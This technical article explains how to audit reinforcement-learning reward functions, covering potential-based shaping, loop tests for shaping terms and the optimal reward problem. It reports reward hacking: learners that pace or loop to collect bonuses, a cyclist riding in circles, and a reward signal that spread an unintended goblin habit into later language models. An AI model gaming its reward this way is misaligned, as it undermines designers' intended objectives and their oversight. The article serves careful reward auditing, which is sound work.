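# Auditing reward functions: telling misspecified terms from terms that help learning

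## What a reward reviewer has to decide

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. Engineers write some reward functions by hand, usually as a sum of several terms, and train others on human judgements about which behaviour is better. The reward function largely determines what the software learns to do, so anyone checking whether a system will do what its designers intend has good reason to read it closely.

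Suppose the system is a four-legged robot, and the stated goal is that it should walk at whatever speed an operator commands. The reviewer finds a term that rewards matching the speed, as the goal requires. Another term rewards the robot each time a foot touches the ground, depending on how long that foot has just spent in the air. The stated goal doesn't mention time in the air, but the term is common in walking robots. *Affordance-Based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Pedipulation* (2026) uses it, with a threshold for the desired time, to encourage longer swing phases (the part of a stride when the foot is off the ground). The reviewer can keep the term, delete it, or investigate further. To choose sensibly, they need some idea of what the term might be for.

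### States, policies and returns

A toy example can define the basic terms. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) describes a teaching tool in which a learner moves around a five-by-five grid, from one corner to a goal in the opposite corner. Two cells are pits, which end the attempt. The learner's *state* is the cell it is in, and an *action* is a move in one of four directions. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or a probability for each action. The learner receives a reward of +10 for reaching the goal, −10 for falling into a pit, and −0.1 for every other step.

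The learner tries to maximise its *return*, which is the sum of all the rewards in an attempt, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1, and Jueng's tool sets it to 0.95 by default. The shortest route to the goal takes eight moves, so the learner receives seven small penalties and then a discounted reward of 10, for a return of 6.38. No policy does better from the starting state. A policy with the highest expected return from every state is an *optimal policy*, and there may be several.

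If the reward for the pit changes from −10 to +5, the trained learner dives into the pit, although the optimal policy is still to walk to the goal. The nearest pit is four moves away, so diving in is worth about 4.0, while walking to the goal is worth 6.38. The learner just hasn't explored enough to find the optimal policy, so its dive doesn't show that the reward is broken. If the pit's reward is raised to +20, diving in is worth about 16.9, so the optimal policy also heads for the pit. Jueng points out that the two learners behave identically, and that only a comparison with the optimal policy tells the cases apart. With 25 cells, a computer can work out that policy exactly. Nobody can do so for a walking robot or a chatbot, which is a large part of why reviewing their rewards is hard.

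### The goal and the number that stands in for it

The *true objective* is a measure of the outcome the designers want. In the grid, that outcome is reaching the goal cell. The *training reward* is the number the learner receives at each step, including anything the designers have added. A *shaping term* is a part of the training reward meant to guide learning rather than measure the outcome.

For a chatbot no one can write the true objective down as a formula. Developers instead collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask people which response is better, and train a network on the answers. This network is the *reward model*. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the standard recipe, which uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one response to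 the other. Training minimises the loss

$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here x is the prompt, y_w the response that people preferred, y_l the one they rejected, r_φ the score from a network with weights φ, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The loss falls as the preferred response's score rises relative to the rejected one's, whatever the reason. If people happened to prefer the longer answer in most pairs, the network can lower its loss by giving longer answers higher scores. A reward model also has no list of terms to read, so a reviewer has to run tests to discover a preference equivalent to the foot air-time term.

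*Misspecification* is a mismatch between the training reward and the true objective that makes worse behaviour score higher. Wang and colleagues call a training reward misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the true objective's ranking. Misspecification can lead to *reward hacking*, in which training shifts the learner towards behaviour that raises the training reward while lowering the true objective. It does not always do so, since the learner may never find behaviour that exploits the mismatch.

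By this definition, the +5 pit is more of a problem than it first appeared. Under the original rewards, a learner that wanders the grid forever has a return of −2, and one that walks straight into a pit has a return of about −8.9. With the pit at +5, falling in has a higher return than wandering. The edit therefore kept the best policy the same but changed the ranking of the policies below it, and that lower part of the ranking is what matters for a learner that has not yet found the goal. The edited reward created the problem, though it is also fair to call the result a failure of exploration.

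### Four explanations for an odd term

The term may measure a real goal that nobody told the reviewer about. The reward in *Learning Humanoid Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2024) includes a penalty on motor torque. The task of following velocity commands does not explain this penalty, but its stated purposes are to save energy and prevent hardware damage, and the people paying for the robot presumably care about both. The same reward function has a bonus for time with the feet off the ground, which looks like guidance for learning but is written in the same style as the penalty.

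*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) offers a way to tell whether a reward term represents a real goal. If a self-driving car's reward includes a correctly weighted term for fuel cost, a strong optimiser may give up a little speed to save fuel, but the designers will be happier with the drive overall. With a penalty for changing lanes, however, the optimiser can keep the penalty low by refusing to move over for a pedestrian who is behaving erratically, which makes the drive worse overall. So the reviewer should ask whether optimising the term could ever lower the overall result. This test assumes that the term is correctly weighted, because a real goal with far too large a weight will fail it too.

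If the term turns out to be guidance, it may be unable to change the best behaviour. A change to the reward is *policy-invariant* if it leaves the set of optimal policies the same. A theorem from 1999 guarantees this for shaping terms of one particular form, however odd they are.

Most shaping terms in robotics have no such guarantee. They help a particular learner but also change the best behaviour, at least slightly. The foot air-time term seems to be one of these. *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking* (2024) describes a version in which each touchdown subtracts 0.4 from the reward and adds the number of seconds the foot was in the air. Steps shorter than 0.4 seconds reduce the reward and longer ones increase it, so the best gait under the full reward will tend to have slower steps than the best gait under the speed goal alone. Whether such a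 term helps depends on the *learning context*, meaning the algorithm, its settings, the length of training and the environment.

The same humanoid shows that these categories can blur. With only the basic terms for following commands, it learned to hop on both feet. This satisfied the commands, but the designers wanted it to walk, so they added to the reward. One could call the addition shaping, or a missing piece of the true objective that they noticed and wrote down. They also found that tuning the exploration noise, without changing the reward, was enough to get walking, which suggests that the hopping was partly due to what the learner happened to try first.

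Finally, the term may be a mistake or, in a reward model, an artefact of the training data. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a recent case. OpenAI's models had started to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Once GPT-5.1 was out, the word "goblin" turned up 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers than before. The company compared outputs to the same task with and without the creatures, and traced the habit to a reward signal intended to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. That signal scored the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. OpenAI had not intended to reward these mentions, and there is no sign that they helped the model learn anything else.

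### What a wrong verdict costs

Deleting a useful term can lower performance by a little or a lot. *PGTT* (2025) reports on a legged robot climbing stairs with 7 cm steps. Without a term that rewards the feet for following a planned stepping phase, its success rate fell from 83.4% to 75.5%. Without a separate penalty on foot contact, it fell only to 82.6%. A case closer to the air-time term comes from *Reinforcement Learning from Wild Animal Videos* (2024), where a robot learned to move from the scores of a video classifier trained on footage of animals. Its training also included a constraint on foot air time. The paper reports that this constraint was critical for learning to walk and run effectively, but also calls it an expedient and suggests that later work might do without it. It was a constraint on training and not a term in the reward, but a reviewer who wanted a simpler setup would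 have been tempted to delete it for the same reason.

If a reviewer deletes a reward term that expresses a real goal, the mistake may not show up in simulation. For example, a robot trained without a torque penalty may walk well there and then wear out its motors in use.

Many reward terms are probably there out of habit. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) notes that rewards for humanoid robots have often had more than 20 terms, and gets robust walking with fewer than 10 by adding a term only when it proves necessary. This is decent evidence that long reward functions contain unnecessary terms, but weaker evidence about any particular term, since one learner may be able to do without a term that another needs.

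Keeping a bad term trains bad behaviour, and the damage can be hard to see. Knox and colleagues warn that shaping can speed up learning while lowering the best performance the learner can reach. The designer sees learning speed up and concludes that the term is working. In one driving project they reviewed, the researchers acknowledged that their car never found the best racing line because the reward encouraged it to always try to stay in the centre of the track.

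A bad reward term can also change behavior outside the setting it was meant for. OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy personality was switched on, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses. Those responses contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in training samples without the personality. Some of the model's outputs, including ones that mentioned creatures, then became training data for later models. OpenAI removed the reward signal after finding the cause, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and still picked up the habit. Goblin mentions are harmless, but a more harmful preference could spread the same way.

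### Whether a reward should contain guidance at all

A reviewer's job would be much easier if everyone followed the textbooks' firm advice on rewards. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in the standard text on reinforcement learning, write that the reward should convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig give nearly the same advice in the standard text on artificial intelligence. They advise this because a learner rewarded for a subgoal can collect that reward without ever reaching the goal. For example, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may capture pieces and lose the game. On this view, a designer who knows something useful about how to do the task should build it into the learner's starting policy or its initial estimates of how good each state is.

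Practitioners mostly don't use rewards that match the true objective exactly. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) explains that such rewards are often *sparse*, for example 1 for success and 0 for everything else. A beginner that never succeeds gets 0 whatever it tries, so it can't learn from the reward how to improve. Longer training might fix this in principle, but *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) notes that learners often need denser signals to discover a sparse goal within a practical training budget.

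The argument for a lenient crash penalty is stronger for self-driving cars. If the penalty is realistic, a beginner that crashes constantly will correctly learn to stay parked, and then it never gets any practice. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer could instead start from a policy that already drives passably, or keep the realistic penalty as the true reward and phase it in, raising its weight from small to full. They add that no fixed, lenient penalty would work for long, because the right amount of leniency depends on how well the car currently drives. The reply seems right, although the designer must then judge when the learner is ready for the heavier penalty.

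Sutton and Barto do not follow their own rule either, as Booth and colleagues point out in a footnote. Their book describes an agent called Dyna-Q+, which practises on a learned model of its environment as well as in the environment itself. It replaces the reward r with r + κ√τ, where τ is the number of time steps since the agent last tried that action in that state, and κ is a small constant. The bonus is unrelated to the task and is there to make the agent retry actions it has not tried recently. When a shortcut opens partway through a maze task, Dyna-Q+ finds it, while the ordinary Dyna-Q agent never does.

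A defender of the textbook could say that this bonus is part of the learning algorithm, added only while the agent practises on its model, and that the reward for the task itself does not include it. That is fair, but anyone who keeps guidance separate from the goal can say the same. Knox and colleagues recommend roughly this separation, with the true reward and the shaping defined separately and the return reported under each. The disagreement about principle is therefore smaller than it sounds, but published work can fall short of that principle. Of the eight driving papers with shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues examined most closely, none explicitly described which part of the reward was the goal and which was guidance.

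## When an added term cannot change the best behaviour

Some shaping terms cannot change which behaviour is best, and a reviewer can often recognise them from their mathematical form alone.

A learner moves along a corridor of three cells, numbered 0, 1 and 2 from left to right, with a goal just beyond cell 2. At each step it moves one cell left or right, except in cell 0, where it can only move right. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt, and every other step gives 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy from cell 1 is to move right twice, for a return of 0.9.

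A designer who wants faster learning might add a bonus of 1 for every step to the right. Since the goal is on the right, this seems harmless. Walking from cell 1 to the goal now returns 1 for the first step and 0.9 × 2 for the second, which makes 2.8. But a learner that paces between cells 1 and 2 forever collects the bonus on every other step:

$$1 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.81} \approx 5.26$$

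If an agent earns a bonus for moving towards a goal and no penalty for moving away, its best policy can be never to finish. A simulated cyclist in a 1998 experiment rode in circles for this reason, and the problem is easy to reproduce with current methods. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained an agent to cross a nine-by-nine grid with a wall or a strip of lava in the way. In one condition, they gave the agent this kind of bonus, based on straight-line distance to the goal. None of the 20 runs with the bonus learned the task, and the trained agents moved in loops in almost every test.

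### The 1999 theorem

The obvious repair is to charge for steps to the left. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out exactly how much to charge. The designer chooses a *potential function* Φ, which assigns a number to each state, usually a higher one for states nearer the goal. A move from state s to state s′ by action a then adds

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

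to the reward. The theorem says that the optimal policies with F are the same as the optimal policies without it, whatever Φ is, as long as its values are bounded and some conditions about endings hold.

In the corridor, let Φ be the cell number, and let the goal have a potential of 0. The two candidate terms then look like this:

| Move | +1 for each step right | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 → 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
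| 1 → 2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 → goal | 1 | −2 |
| 1 → 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 → 1 | 0 | −1.1 |

Walking from cell 1 to the goal returns 0.8 + 0.9 × (1 − 2) = −0.1, and pacing returns −1. Walking to the goal is therefore better by 0.9, the same margin as without the added term. Someone who saw only the right-hand column would probably report a bug, because its largest penalty is for reaching the goal.

The proof takes one line. Along any path s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted sum of the term is

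$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each step adds the potential of the state it enters, and the next step subtracts the same amount at the same discount, so everything cancels except the first and last terms. If the path goes on forever, the last term shrinks to 0 because it is multiplied by γ^T. If the path ends in a state with potential 0, the last term is 0. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which is fixed before the learner acts. Every policy that starts in cell 1 therefore loses exactly 1, whether it walks to the goal, paces or does something else.

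In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the original paper, Klassen (2016) points out that the shift applies to every policy, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal too. A potential-based term therefore preserves the whole ranking of policies, whereas changing the pit's reward to +5 in the earlier grid example kept the best policy but reordered the ones below it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar add that, because the cancellation happens along every path, the result also covers agents that see only part of their surroundings, even if the designer computes Φ from a full map that the agent never sees.

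### In what sense no other form will do

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any added term that is not potential-based may produce suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made" about the environment. Some of these terms still do no harm in a given environment. In the corridor, a bonus of 0.2 for each step right is not potential-based, but it does not change the best policy. From cell 2, finishing is worth 1.2, while pacing is worth only about 0.95.

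Whether a bonus is small enough to be safe depends on the corridor. Suppose the door to the goal sticks and opens on only one try in ten. Repeatedly trying the door from cell 2 is then worth about 0.63 with the bonus included. Pacing is worth more, although without the bonus trying the door is the only way to get any reward. A designer who did not know that the door sticks could not have known that 0.2 was too much. A potential-based term would have left the best behaviour unchanged whether or not the door sticks.

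*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) showed that partial knowledge of the environment mostly doesn't give designers more freedom in choosing added terms. Suppose the designer can rule out some moves as impossible, such as a robot teleporting across a room, but knows nothing else. Potential-based terms are still the only ones that are safe for every remaining environment and every true reward, provided that wherever two next states are possible, different actions might lead to them.

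So a term that lacks the form might still be harmless, but someone has to check it in the particular environment. Rewards that language models write as code will usually need this check. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) states that its generated rewards have no invariance guarantee, since they lack the discount correction and can include other terms, such as penalties for stagnation. It also warns about one-time milestone bonuses. An agent can't collect these repeatedly, but they can still change which path is best. In the corridor, with a single bonus of 0.2 for visiting cell 0, an agent gets a higher return from cell 1 by walking away from the goal to cell 0 and then back (0.93 instead of 0.9).

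### Testing a term by going round in loops

A reviewer often meets a term as code, with no potential function in sight. The cancellation argument offers a way to find out whether there is one. Take any loop that leaves a state s₀ and returns to it after L steps. If the term is potential-based, its discounted sum round the loop must be

$$(\gamma^L - 1)\,\Phi(s_0)$$

The reviewer can measure the sum and solve for Φ(s₀). Every loop through that state has to give the same answer.

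With the potential-based term in the table's right-hand column, both short loops through cell 1 sum to −0.19, which correctly implies a potential of 1. With the plain bonus, the loop 1 → 2 → 1 sums to 1 and implies a potential of −5.26, while the loop 1 → 0 → 1 sums to 0.9 and implies −4.74. No potential function can have both values at cell 1. Paths that end give another check, because the sum along them must be −Φ(s₀). The bonuses on the path from cell 1 to the goal sum to 1.9, which implies a third value, −1.9.

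The size of these disagreements also shows how strongly the term favours one behaviour over another. From cell 1, pacing collects 5.26 in bonuses and finishing collects 1.9, so the bonus favours pacing by 3.36, while the true reward favours finishing by only 0.9. In a larger system, an auditor can run the same check by switching off every other part of the reward, running several policies from the same starting state, and comparing their returns. For a potential-based term the returns agree, apart from small differences if the runs stop early.

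A reviewer can sometimes do the test in their head. The walking robot's air-time term, with its threshold of 0.4 seconds, is an example. A stride is a loop because it returns the legs to the same posture. The term's sum is positive over strides with a swing of 0.5 seconds and negative over strides with a swing of 0.3 seconds. If the term were potential-based, its sums over all loops through one posture would have the same sign, since γ^L − 1 is always negative. The air-time term is therefore not potential-based, so it is not guaranteed to leave the best gait unchanged.

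The test can be misapplied in two ways. The first is to object to any loop that contains a positive step. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that individual steps round a loop can have positive shaping rewards, as 1 → 2 does in the corridor, and that only the discounted total matters. The second is to add up rewards from a training log without discounting them. One of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's potentials is negative everywhere except at the end, so an agent that stands still collects a small positive reward at every step. Over an attempt of 324 steps, the undiscounted total can exceed 3, and someone reading the log could wrongly conclude that the agent gains by idling.

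Larger environments have too many loops to list, so fitting a potential is more practical. The reviewer samples moves and chooses Φ by least squares to bring γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) as close as possible to the suspect term. Jenner and colleagues proved that any reward function over finitely many states splits in this way into a potential-based part and a remainder, and that the remainder is unique once the weight of each move is fixed. Researchers use similar fits to make learned rewards easier to read, but here the reviewer uses the fit to find the remainder.

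For the plain bonus in the corridor, with equal weights and the goal's potential held at 0, the best fit is Φ = −2.25, −1.71 and −1.13 for the three cells. Subtracting the corresponding shaping term leaves between 0.29 and 0.41 on each of the four moves that stay inside the corridor, and −0.13 on the step into the goal. Without this harmless part, the "bonus for progress" rewards moving around the corridor and slightly penalises reaching the goal.

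A small remainder can still be unsafe because it can accumulate. With γ = 0.99, a remainder of 0.01 on every step of an endless loop gives a discounted total of 1, as much as the goal is worth. The reviewer should compare the remainder's total along plausible policies with the differences in true return between them, rather than judge it by its size on a single step.

### Conditions that are easy to break

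The last step of the corridor gets −2 because the goal has a potential of 0. Many programmers would find it more natural to give the goal a potential of 3, which changes the −2 to +0.7. Walking to the goal is still the best policy, since it returns 2.33 from cell 1 and pacing still returns −1. But suppose someone then adds a worthless second exit off cell 1 and gives it the next number, 4, as its potential. Leaving through it returns 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 2.6, so the best policy is now to take the worthless exit. If both exits have a potential of 0, the goal returns −0.1 and the worthless exit returns −1, so the goal is the better exit again.

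Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, explained this failure with a more extreme pair of exits. One is worth 100 and has a potential of 10, and the other is worth 0 and has a potential of 1,000. The learner prefers the worthless exit for any discount factor above 10/99. The proof's term γ^TΦ(s_T) no longer vanishes, and its value depends on which final state the learner's actions lead to. Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to 0 wherever an attempt stops, including when time runs out. If another attempt passes through the same state without stopping, the ordinary potential applies there.

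Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep the ordinary potential when time runs out, apparently against this advice. Either choice can be right, depending on the algorithm. If the algorithm treats the time limit as a real ending, the potential has to be 0. If it adds an estimate of what the learner would have collected had the attempt continued, the ordinary potential is right, because the attempt has not really ended. A reviewer has to check the training code to see which case applies.

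Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) miss the condition on endings in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*. They use a language model to score how far along a task each state is, and use the scores as a potential. Their proof assumes attempts that go on forever, so the discounted final potential vanishes, but their numerical check uses an environment that can end after two steps. With a potential of 1 everywhere and a true best return of 0.9, they report a shaped return of 0.71. A potential of 0 at the end would have given −0.1, and the difference of 0.81 is the terminal state's potential, discounted twice. The best policy stayed the same under all four potentials they tried, but with a potential of −3 at the end, never finishing would have beaten finishing.

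Devlin and Kudenko (2012) state in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that the discount inside the term must also match the learner's own. Dropping it leaves Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which can change the best behaviour even though its raw sum round any loop is exactly zero. In the corridor, pacing from cell 1 earns +1 and then −1 repeatedly, and the learner's discount makes each gain count for slightly more than the loss after it. Pacing therefore returns 0.53, while the goal returns only 0.10. A discount factor closer to 1 doesn't help. At 0.99, pacing still returns about 0.50 and the goal returns 0.01, because the error on each step is smaller but the learner gives weight to more steps.

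Devlin and Kudenko's main result is that the guarantee also holds when the potential changes during training, as it will if a program learns Φ along the way. Earlier proofs assumed a fixed Φ, and some researchers wrongly believed that the potential had to settle before the learner could. If the learner enters a state when its potential is 2, the next step must subtract 2, even if the potential has since dropped to 1. The terms then cancel as they do for a fixed Φ, even if the potential is random and never settles. If the code looks up the new value instead, the learner keeps part of what it received on entering, and the guarantee no longer holds.

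Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, meet all of these conditions with a learned potential. They show pairs of images to a small vision-language model, ask which is closer to the goal, and train a preference model on the answers. They use the preference model's score as the potential and set it to 0 at terminal states. Whenever the preference model improves, they recompute the shaping rewards of all stored moves, so both potentials in each shaping term come from the same version of the model. The vision-language model's answers are often wrong, but these errors can only slow learning, whereas a reward built directly from the answers could change the robot's best behaviour.

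### An attempt to make any advice safe

Potentials describe states, but people often want to give advice about actions, such as "go right or down". Converting that advice into a potential by hand is awkward. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) proposed a way to convert any advice automatically.

Their method trains a second value function alongside the main one. It learns from the advice with its sign reversed, and its current estimates Φ(s, a), one for each action in each state, act as a changing potential. They showed that once these estimates settle, the resulting shaping term equals the original advice on average. On a 20-by-20 grid, a learner given a plain bonus for moving right or down got worse over time because it learned to collect the bonus in loops. A learner given the converted advice found the goal faster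 than one given no advice.

This potential causes difficulty because it depends on the action. In the ordinary theorem, every action in a state loses the same Φ(s), so their order cannot change. Here each action loses its own Φ(s, a), so the order can change unless the learner adds that amount back before comparing them. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the amount to add back was the potential's initial value. They started all the estimates at 0, so by their argument they could skip the correction.

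Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found the mistake in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020). The initial value is the right correction only for the first action. After that, the learner must add back the current value, which is no longer 0. On a two-by-two grid with advice that rewarded moving away from the goal, the 2015 method never settled on the shortest path, even with more exploration.

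In hindsight, the 2015 paper's two claims were hard to reconcile. If the settled term equals the advice on average, the learner optimises the true reward plus the advice, just as it did with the plain bonus. The learner may have succeeded on the larger grid only because 100 attempts were too few for the problem to appear.

Adding back the current value restores the guarantee but removes the benefit. On the small grid with good advice, the corrected learner was slower than one with no advice. Behboudian and colleagues therefore suggested leaving the reward unchanged and using the advice to bias the learner's choice of actions at the start of training, with the bias decreasing to zero on a fixed schedule. This worked with both good and bad advice on the small grid, but they chose a faster schedule for the bad advice, and a designer will not always know whether the advice is good.

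Exploration bonuses raise a similar problem, since they depend on what the learner has already tried and not just on its current state. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) gives a method for converting many of these bonuses into a form that preserves the optimal policies. The method requires that a bonus not depend on the learner's future actions, which excludes most bonuses that reward a learner for keeping its options open. Reviewers checking a claim that a bonus preserves the optimal policies should look at what the potential depends on, since that was the source of the 2015 error.

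### What the guarantee leaves open

The theorem is about optimal policies, and real training stops before it reaches one. Some simple learners keep a table with an estimated value for each action in each state, and pick actions by comparing the estimates. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization*, proved that giving these learners a fixed potential Φ has the same effect on their behaviour throughout training as adding Φ to the table's starting values. Textbooks advise designers to put their knowledge into the initial estimates and not into the reward, but for these learners the two are equivalent when the knowledge is expressed as a fixed potential.

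A potential is therefore a first guess at how good each state is, and the ideal guess is the state's true value under the best policy. In the corridor these values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Using them as the potential gives every step towards the goal a total reward of 0, while the steps left from cells 1 and 2 get −0.17 and −0.19. Each total is the action's *optimal advantage*, which measures how much worse the action is than the best one available in that state. The learner therefore gets feedback on a mistake immediately, without having to reach the goal first.

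Even this ideal can fail in practice. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) tested it on a 25-by-25 grid. When all the estimates in the table started at 1 or at −1, the learner did not converge within 100,000 steps. When they started at 0.01, it converged quickly. The first time the learner tries an action, the estimate for that action rises only if the reward exceeds (1 − γ) times the starting value. If the starting values are too high, the estimates for good actions fall along with those for bad ones, and if they are too low, the estimate rises for whatever action the learner tries first, even a bad one.

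The designer can correct for this by adding a constant to the potential of every state that does not end the attempt. In the corridor, subtracting 3 gives the cells potentials of −3, −2 and −1 and leaves the goal at 0. Reaching the goal is still worth 0.9 more than pacing, but the total reward is now positive for every step right (1.2, 1.1 and 2) and negative for every step left (−0.7 and −0.8). With the original numbering, a learner whose estimates started at 0 would have lowered its estimate for the step into the goal the first time it took that step. In Müller and Kudenko's grid experiments with a reward only at the goal, the learner reached the best policy within 250,000 steps only when the constant suited its starting estimates. On Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, only two of the constants they tried produced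 reliable solutions.

The shift has a drawback at the exits. If the worthless exit is put back beside cell 1, with its potential correctly at 0, stepping through it gives an immediate reward of 2, against 1.1 for the step towards the goal. Going to the goal is still better overall, at 2.9, but an agent that has just started training won't have learned this yet.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured the same effect with lava. Their potential was minus the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start. It was 0 in the lava because lava ends the attempt. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava earned about +0.5, while the best step forward earned about +0.12. During the first 500,000 steps of training, 53% of attempts ended in lava, compared with 23% without shaping. This is only wasteful in a simulation, but it could be a serious problem on a physical robot that learns by trial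 and error, and the guarantee does not protect against it.

The choice of potential also mattered. On the lava task, a potential based on the shortest walkable path raised final success from 76% to 93%, while one based on straight-line distance gave no detectable benefit over no shaping. Both are guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged. They probably differed in how much they helped because the agent's main difficulty was finding the one gap in the lava, and only the shortest-path potential leads to it.

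On an easier task, with a wall in place of the lava and a narrower field of view, three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned, while all ten unshaped runs succeeded. The cause is unknown. In the failed runs, attempts that timed out collected more undiscounted reward than attempts that reached the goal, but shifting the potential to reverse that effect still left two runs in ten that never learned. Ten runs are too few to estimate how often such failures happen. The straight-line potential also consistently slowed learning on this task, which would have been reason enough to delete it even though it provably cannot change the best behaviour.

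## Terms that help a limited learner although they are not part of the goal

Some shaping terms change the best behaviour but are still worth having, because a real learner may never find the best behaviour anyway. In the three-cell corridor, suppose a planner considers every sequence of moves up to a fixed length, takes the first move of the best one, and then plans again, choosing at random between equally good first moves. If it looks only one step ahead, the goal is out of range from cell 1, so it moves at random until it enters cell 2. With a bonus of 1 for every step right, it walks straight to the goal, although the same bonus makes an ideal learner pace back and forth forever.

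Starting from cell 1, three planners behave as follows:

| Steps the planner looks ahead | Goal reward only | With +1 for each step right | With γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wanders, then reaches the goal | Goes straight to the goal | Goes straight to the goal |
| 2 | Goes straight to the goal | Goes straight to the goal | Paces forever |
| 3 | Goes straight to the goal | Paces forever | Reaches the goal, sometimes after a detour |

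With the plain bonus, the three-step planner turns back in cell 2 because going left, right and then out returns 0.9 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.52, while leaving at once returns 2. With the potential-based term, the two-step planner also turns back in cell 2, because going left and then right returns −1.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.38, while leaving returns 1 − 2 = −1. Its two steps end back in cell 2, before the potential of that cell is subtracted on leaving, so the terms don't cancel and the invariance theorem doesn't apply to a planner with such a short horizon.

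### Choosing a reward to suit the learner

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated the reward a learner receives from the measure by which its designer judges it. They called that measure *fitness*, because they wanted to explain how evolution might have given animals their drives. Fitness plays the role of the true objective. The *optimal reward problem* is to find the training reward whose learner achieves the highest expected fitness. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

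$$r^*_A = \arg\max_{r \in R_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\,E\rangle}\big[F(h)\big]$$

Here A is the learner, including its algorithm and settings, and R_A is the set of candidate rewards. E is an environment drawn from a distribution P. The history h records everything that happens while A learns in E with reward r. F(h) is the fitness of that whole history, so mistakes made early in training count against r.

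If the candidate rewards include the goal itself, the best of them is by definition at least as good as the goal, but this doesn't tell a designer how often another reward does better. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argued that whether another reward does better depends on the learner's limits. A learner with no limits, given the goal as its reward, already does as well on the goal as any behaviour can, so no other reward can improve on it. A learner with too little time, memory or foresight falls short of that, and a different reward may lead it to better behaviour.

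### A penalty for thirst that fitness never mentions

The main example from 2009 is a simulated animal in a six-by-six grid. Walls divide the grid into four rooms joined by gaps. One corner always has food and another always has water, and the program picks the two corners at random for each new animal. The animal can move, eat or drink, but it can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. Eating stops its hunger for one step, while drinking stops its thirst, which then returns with probability 0.1 at each step. Fitness is the number of steps on which the animal is not hungry, so drinking adds nothing to it directly.

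The animal uses Q-learning, a standard method for learners that keep a table of estimated values. It lives for 75,000 steps. A reward function for this animal is four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 such functions, and the winner was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A reward that matched fitness would have the same value across each row. Many rewards did better than the best one of that kind, and all of them penalised thirst. The researchers measured the penalty on the top row, where the animal spends nearly all its time, as −0.01 − (−0.05) = 0.04. Fitness peaked sharply at a penalty of 0.04. Some rewards with other penalties kept the animal free of thirst for much more of its life, but it then ate too rarely.

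The penalty probably helps because it gives the animal feedback as soon as it drinks. With the goal alone as reward, a drink leads to nothing until the animal has crossed the grid and eaten, and the table has to pass the value of eating back one step at a time. Given a long enough life, the animal would learn to drink without the penalty. The penalty isn't harmless in the sense of the 1999 theorem, since a large enough one would make it best never to leave the water.

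The important difference in this reward is the one on the top row, although it is less than a tenth the size of the one on the bottom row, which a reviewer would probably notice first. On the bottom row, a meal earns twice as much if the animal is thirsty afterwards, but the animal can't influence whether it is. It must be free of thirst to eat, and thirst then returns by chance, so every meal earns 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.55 on average, and the difference has no effect on the best behaviour.

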